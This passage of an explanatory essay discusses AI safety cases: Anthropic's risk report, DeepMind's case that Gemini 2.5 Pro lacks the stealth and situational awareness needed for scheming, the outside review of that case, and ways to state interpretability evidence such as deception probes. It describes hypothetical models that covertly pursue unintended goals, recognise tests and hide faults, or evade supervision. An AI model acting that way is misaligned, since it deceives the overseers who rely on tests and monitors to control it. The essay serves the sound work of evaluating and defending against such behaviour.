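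Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the plan "doesn't quite work". Without monitoring, current models could already do frightening things. He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that an unusual context might occasionally turn one harmful. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument about control either. The team instead described nine routes to catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims about them. They spent six months on the work and talked to hundreds of people.

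Anthropic called the result a "risk report" because "safety case" suggests a rigour based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have. The choice was sensible, since an aviation regulator might have taken "safety case" to mean that such statistics existed.

Anthropic also replaced its earlier commitments with a substantially new version in February 2026, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has applied since July. The policy centers on risk reports, sets rules for their contents, publication and external review, and provides for a separate safety roadmap. The 2024 sketch therefore does not describe what Anthropic has to prove today.

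Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the company now combines evidence. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, which include Mythos 5. Four weaker claims support it. Such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, and also given the company's alignment assessment. It is "somewhat unlikely" given experience with deliberately adversarial training, and also given an examination of how Anthropic trained these models.

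Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but these four may share a weakness. If earlier models recognised their tests and hid the same fault as the new model, both the experience with them and the new assessment would be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in the report's limitations, where it notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### One result and three readers

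Anthropic's 2024 sketch set out its claims separately, which helped researchers cooperate. Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at Apollo Research, could question how to find the features without disputing the rest. Some of the terms were also definite enough for claims using them to be tested and found false. For example, researchers can check whether a feature activates more than a handful of times, although nobody has yet shown how to identify a feature of "high concern".

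Most people will never read the separate claims, though. They will see a sentence such as "interpretability found no deception", perhaps in a summary, and infer the missing details from their own work.

| Reader | What the sentence seems to mean | What the reader may do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A particular detector raised no alarm on the data we gave it | Try another detector |
| Product manager | The model does not deceive people | Approve the launch |
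| Regulator | The company understands the model well enough to rule out deception | Ask for fewer safeguards |

Only the researcher's reading is justified. The developer in the invented example could prevent the others by writing this:

> We ran a detector for hidden harmful aims on this model, using 20,000 test conversations, and it raised no alarm. In earlier tests, it caught 32 of 40 models in which outsiders had planted such aims, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 200 models without them. We do not know how well it detects aims that nobody planted. Before the test, we put the chance of hidden harmful aims at 5%. We now put it between 1% and 4%. We would not release the model based on this result alone.

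The researcher can still argue about whether the 40 planted cases were realistic. The product manager learns that the launch needs other evidence, and the regulator knows to ask what that evidence is. If the developer has room for only one sentence, it should include the detection rate, as in "A detector that misses one in five planted cases found no hidden harmful aims in this model."

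## What outside reviewers ask of a frontier AI safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of dangerous scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case relies on tests of the model's behaviour and uses no evidence from its internals. Outside reviewers then spent three months looking for weak points in the case, and many of their objections would apply equally to a safety case based on interpretability.

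### DeepMind's claim

Mary Phuong and colleagues presented the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in internal use, even if it was misaligned. They argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

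This avoids having to prove that the model has good aims, which is harder. DeepMind gathered evidence by giving the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and published the tests so that others could use them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe how six people examined the case, each for about a day a week. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and attacking safety arguments that one of the six, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the tendency of safety case writers to look for confirmation.

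### What the reviewers found

The reviewers first struggled to establish what DeepMind was claiming. They could not tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was only research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.

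The reviewers also disputed the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. The argument's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders.

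The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so neither shows that a schemer would succeed. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' threshold. CrowdStrike is still a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm, because a single bad change got through without anyone having to hide it.

On the second step, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks a certain ability, and a model without it would fail a set of tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises that 50% estimate to 95%. But if the tests are so narrow that even a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the estimate only to about 61%.

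The reviewers did not publish figures like these because they considered them too subjective and because the tests overlapped. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the abilities DeepMind tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported the claim and two others were weak evidence against it.

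The reviewers also argued that behavioural tests alone could never be enough for a system this dangerous. In other industries, they wrote, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this by testing, with the usual 95% confidence, would take about three billion realistic trials without a failure. No interpretability method comes near that standard either. It is a harsh standard for what may have been a research paper, and the reviewers acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

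### What evidence from internals could add

The reviewers pointed out that a behavioural test cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but did not act on it. They noted that DeepMind had not used interpretability to investigate this.

Researchers could have trained a probe to detect whether the model represented the relevant facts about its situation during the tests. If the model did represent them, its failures would be poor evidence that it lacked awareness. If the probe found nothing, it might have missed the representation. Steering the model to strengthen its representation of those facts could provide stronger evidence. If the model still failed, a lack of skill would become a more likely explanation than a failure to notice the facts, but researchers would also have to show that the steering had not made the model worse at everything.

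Many of the other objections would remain. No probe can show how carefully Google's staff check the model's code, or what counts as severe harm. Interpretability evidence from short tests would also be just as hard to apply to weeks of real use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence as a category separate from behavioural evidence, but cites only six core references for mechanistic evidence and more than 20 for behavioural evidence. The review's recommendations for developers show the same imbalance. Ideally, trusted reviewers would run the tests themselves, read transcripts, watch the monitors at work and vary the prompts. The list does not mention activations, so a developer could allow all of this without letting anyone check a claim about the model's internals.

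### Two traditions behind "safety case"

AI alignment researchers wrote the DeepMind case, but its reviewers judged it by the standards of safety engineering. The two fields share the term "safety case" but expect different things from it. Feakins and colleagues, from the engineering tradition, call the AI versions "alignment safety cases". They say these cases start too late, leave out arguments and often lack the systematic study of hazards that should come first.

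An engineer lists everything that could cause harm, removes what can be removed, and reduces the probability or severity of the rest. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then does so in writing. For example, a language model may learn about chemical weapons from training data that may be too large to clean completely. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another safeguard because that training is imperfect, and records who accepted the remaining risk. An alignment safety case is more likely to start with one frightening ability and address whether the finished model has it.

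*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an influential account from alignment researchers, lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An engineer would recognise all four but also want to see the study of hazards that led to the objectives. The DeepMind case was weak on scope even by the alignment researchers' own account.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers can't justify safety cases by their success in aviation and nuclear power if they leave out the methods that produced it. This is a strong objection, but it does not show that those methods would work for AI, and Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative ones to work poorly on neural networks. They also admit that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a standard risk assessment would seem to treat the harm as infinite. They propose using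 a British principle that lets a company stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but someone would still have to decide what is disproportionate when everyone's life is at stake.

The alignment side has a partial reply in UK AISI's description of a safety case that a developer revises throughout development. The developer might consult it when deciding whether to train a model to refuse certain requests, and an incident team might use it after someone publishes a way around the safeguards. This is close to what the engineers want, although it describes what developers could do rather than what they have done. Some alignment researchers add that their problem is different in kind because a model, unlike an aircraft engine, might try to mislead its inspectors. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that engineers have traditionally kept safety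 cases separate from security cases, which involve an opponent.

### A boundary object for three groups

A group of AI safety researchers had earlier proposed treating safety cases as boundary objects between basic science, applied science and government. Applied scientists would build a safety case from tests and experiments. Basic scientists would draw questions from it, since each unsupported assumption shows where theory is missing. Policymakers would see it as a standard they could write into law.

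The proposal compares AI with nuclear power. American regulators require the designers of a new reactor to show that the theoretical chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can calculate this chance from nuclear physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory for neural networks. The researchers therefore regarded strong safety cases for very advanced AI as hypothetical, but thought that trying to write them could still direct research. They thought much of mechanistic interpretability was well placed to contribute because applied scientists can easily see its relevance to safety.

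UK AISI already uses safety cases to organise shared research of the kind Star had in mind. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how the institute's alignment team divides a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel, some with mathematical proofs and others with experiments. The government's part in the proposal is less developed, since a legislature would need to know what makes a safety case adequate, and the two traditions disagree about that.

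The DeepMind case passes the first of the three tests, joint action, because people from different fields worked on the same argument and raised specific objections to it. It does worse on the second because, although its own tests are exact, terms such as "severe harm" and "basic situational awareness" were too vague for reviewers to say what would refute the claim. The result of the third test depends on whether DeepMind relied on the case when it released the model. If it did, the reviewers found the conflicting meanings about a year too late.

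### Checking what the decision-maker understands

A good safety case is of little use to an executive who signs it without understanding it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that British nuclear regulation treats a safety case as a way for the people responsible to show that they understand the risks. The document is weaker evidence of that understanding when staff are in a hurry or AI tools write it. People also tend to think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

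Bloomfield uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's definition of understanding, which includes being able to use what one knows to reason and act. Understanding can also involve deliberate simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose. Ferrier's map of the human brain, copied from monkeys, was true enough for clinicians to compare notes but not for surgery. Similarly, a simplified label such as "deception feature" may help a researcher choose the next experiment but be too crude for deciding whether to release a model. Bloomfield also borrows Hannah Arendt's warning that people facing something unprecedented often force it into familiar categories.

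Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, turn this into a procedure. A decision-maker has to understand four things:

1. the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence;
2. the system and the setting in which people will use it;
3. the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
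4. why this is the right decision to be making, rather than some alternative.

For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to reason about it, explain it, challenge it, revise it and predict how it would change. The tests include retelling the formal argument as a story, defending it without help from software, and dealing with a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI. An executive may rely on a colleague's understanding, but has to say so and justify doing so.

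The executive also keeps a list of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an executive who relies on a detector of hidden aims, like the invented one in the previous case, may not know how it combines thousands of activations. This may not matter if the detector's error rates are reliable. But the decision does depend on whether the planted faults resemble real ones. An executive who does not know this should find out, explain why someone else's judgement is good enough, or put off the decision.

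This procedure tests how well people understand a decision, which is different from interpretability. A manager could pass every test even if nobody understood the network, as long as the safety case relied on other safeguards and the manager knew that. A researcher who had traced the relevant circuit might fail because they didn't know who would use the product.

### The robot company

Four people tried the procedure over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and Bloomfield. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The team considered whether DeepMind's safety case could form part of RobotCorp's own.

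DeepMind's argument was of limited use. It covered only internal deployment at Google, whereas RobotCorp would buy the model and run it without Google's supervision. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. Several objections to the original case, including some DeepMind had raised itself, were still unanswered. The team kept the argument in its draft only as additional support, and planned to remove it from a later version.

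The team restricted the agent to product development and designed new controls, but did not have enough evidence that the controls would work. In the end they changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. When they compared their case with official advice on untrustworthy employees, they also found that they had not considered an AI influencing RobotCorp's staff. The procedure evidently helped them to think, but the draft still contained a target of 1 in 10,000 that nobody had derived.

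Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four things and all five abilities, but nobody took them. It is therefore unknown whether the tests measure understanding, or whether people who pass make better decisions. The team reported that writing the tests made them notice gaps in their own knowledge. That is encouraging, but they had spent weeks on the case, which a busy chief executive would not do. The chief executive might instead rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle how to justify such a chain.

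### Do different audiences draw the same meaning?

Reviewers who receive interpretability evidence also need a way to judge the method behind it. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST with five tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. They illustrate it with four methods:

- iRF finds stable combinations of factors, such as genes, in a model made of many decision trees.
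- CD-T traces which internal components and words influence a language model. Their example is a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports.
- SPEX hides parts of a language model's input to find which combinations affect the answer.
- GCT suggests which concepts activate a region of the brain, then tests the suggestion with specially written stories.

| Tier | What it asks | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
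|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the model accurate, and the interpretation faithful and useful? | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Have independent experts checked it? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Is its meaning stable and shared across audiences? | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4 | Does it work on many other tasks? | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
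| 5 | Has it led to predictions that new experiments confirmed? | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The third tier is the most relevant to boundary objects. It requires a method to give similar results for similar inputs and to present them in language that different professions read the same way. Sanchez and Yu mention "bias", which means systematic error to a statistician but may suggest discrimination to a regulator. CD-T gets only a partial rating on this tier because its circuits describe how a computation flows, while a urologist wants clinical reasons. Experts found the words it highlighted relevant, but nobody has shown that experts can reliably connect the circuits to a diagnosis.

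The ratings are less convincing than the questions. Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of work on iRF, so iRF unsurprisingly does best. iRF's top rating in the third tier rests partly on its rules being clear to biologists, who are only one audience. Sanchez and Yu also call their assessments of the other three methods brief demonstrations.

A good test of shared meaning would combine this tier with the predictive ability that Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to have. An engineer, a lawyer and a product manager would each read "the probe found no deception" and say whether the finding would still hold if the model gained internet access. If they disagreed, the developer would know to rewrite the sentence before anyone relied on it. They could still use "interpretability" in different senses, as long as they read that finding the same way.

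### What an interpretability claim has to state

Suppose a company wants to let its engineers use a coding model, and part of its safety case is that the model behaves well for reasons other than recognising tests. "Interpretability shows that the model does not know when it is being tested" would not survive a review like the one DeepMind received. This invented version would give reviewers something to examine:

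| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether 40 engineers may use the model for code that a colleague will check |
| System | Version 3.1, with access to files but not to the internet |
| Finding | A probe found no sign that the model recognised a test in 5,000 coding sessions |
| Error rates | The probe detected recognition in 90 of 100 sessions where the model had mentioned a test, and raised 2 false alarms in 100 ordinary sessions |
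| Link to behaviour | Steering the model away from recognising tests did not make it behave worse |
| Main doubt | The probe may miss recognition that the model never puts into words |
| Expiry | After three months, or sooner if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools |
| Outside check | A named team ran the probe on sessions of its own choosing |

The expiry date matters because developers keep trying to improve their models. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so DeepMind had a commercial reason to build the ability that its safety case described as missing. The outside check requires more access than the reviewers asked for, but a company worried about secrecy could let the team run the probe on the company's premises.

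The main doubt is the hardest entry to write honestly, because here it concerns the cases that matter most. The company could record the doubt and go ahead if the engineers' colleagues would catch any harmful code anyway, but it would have to resolve the doubt first if the safety case depends on the model not recognising tests.
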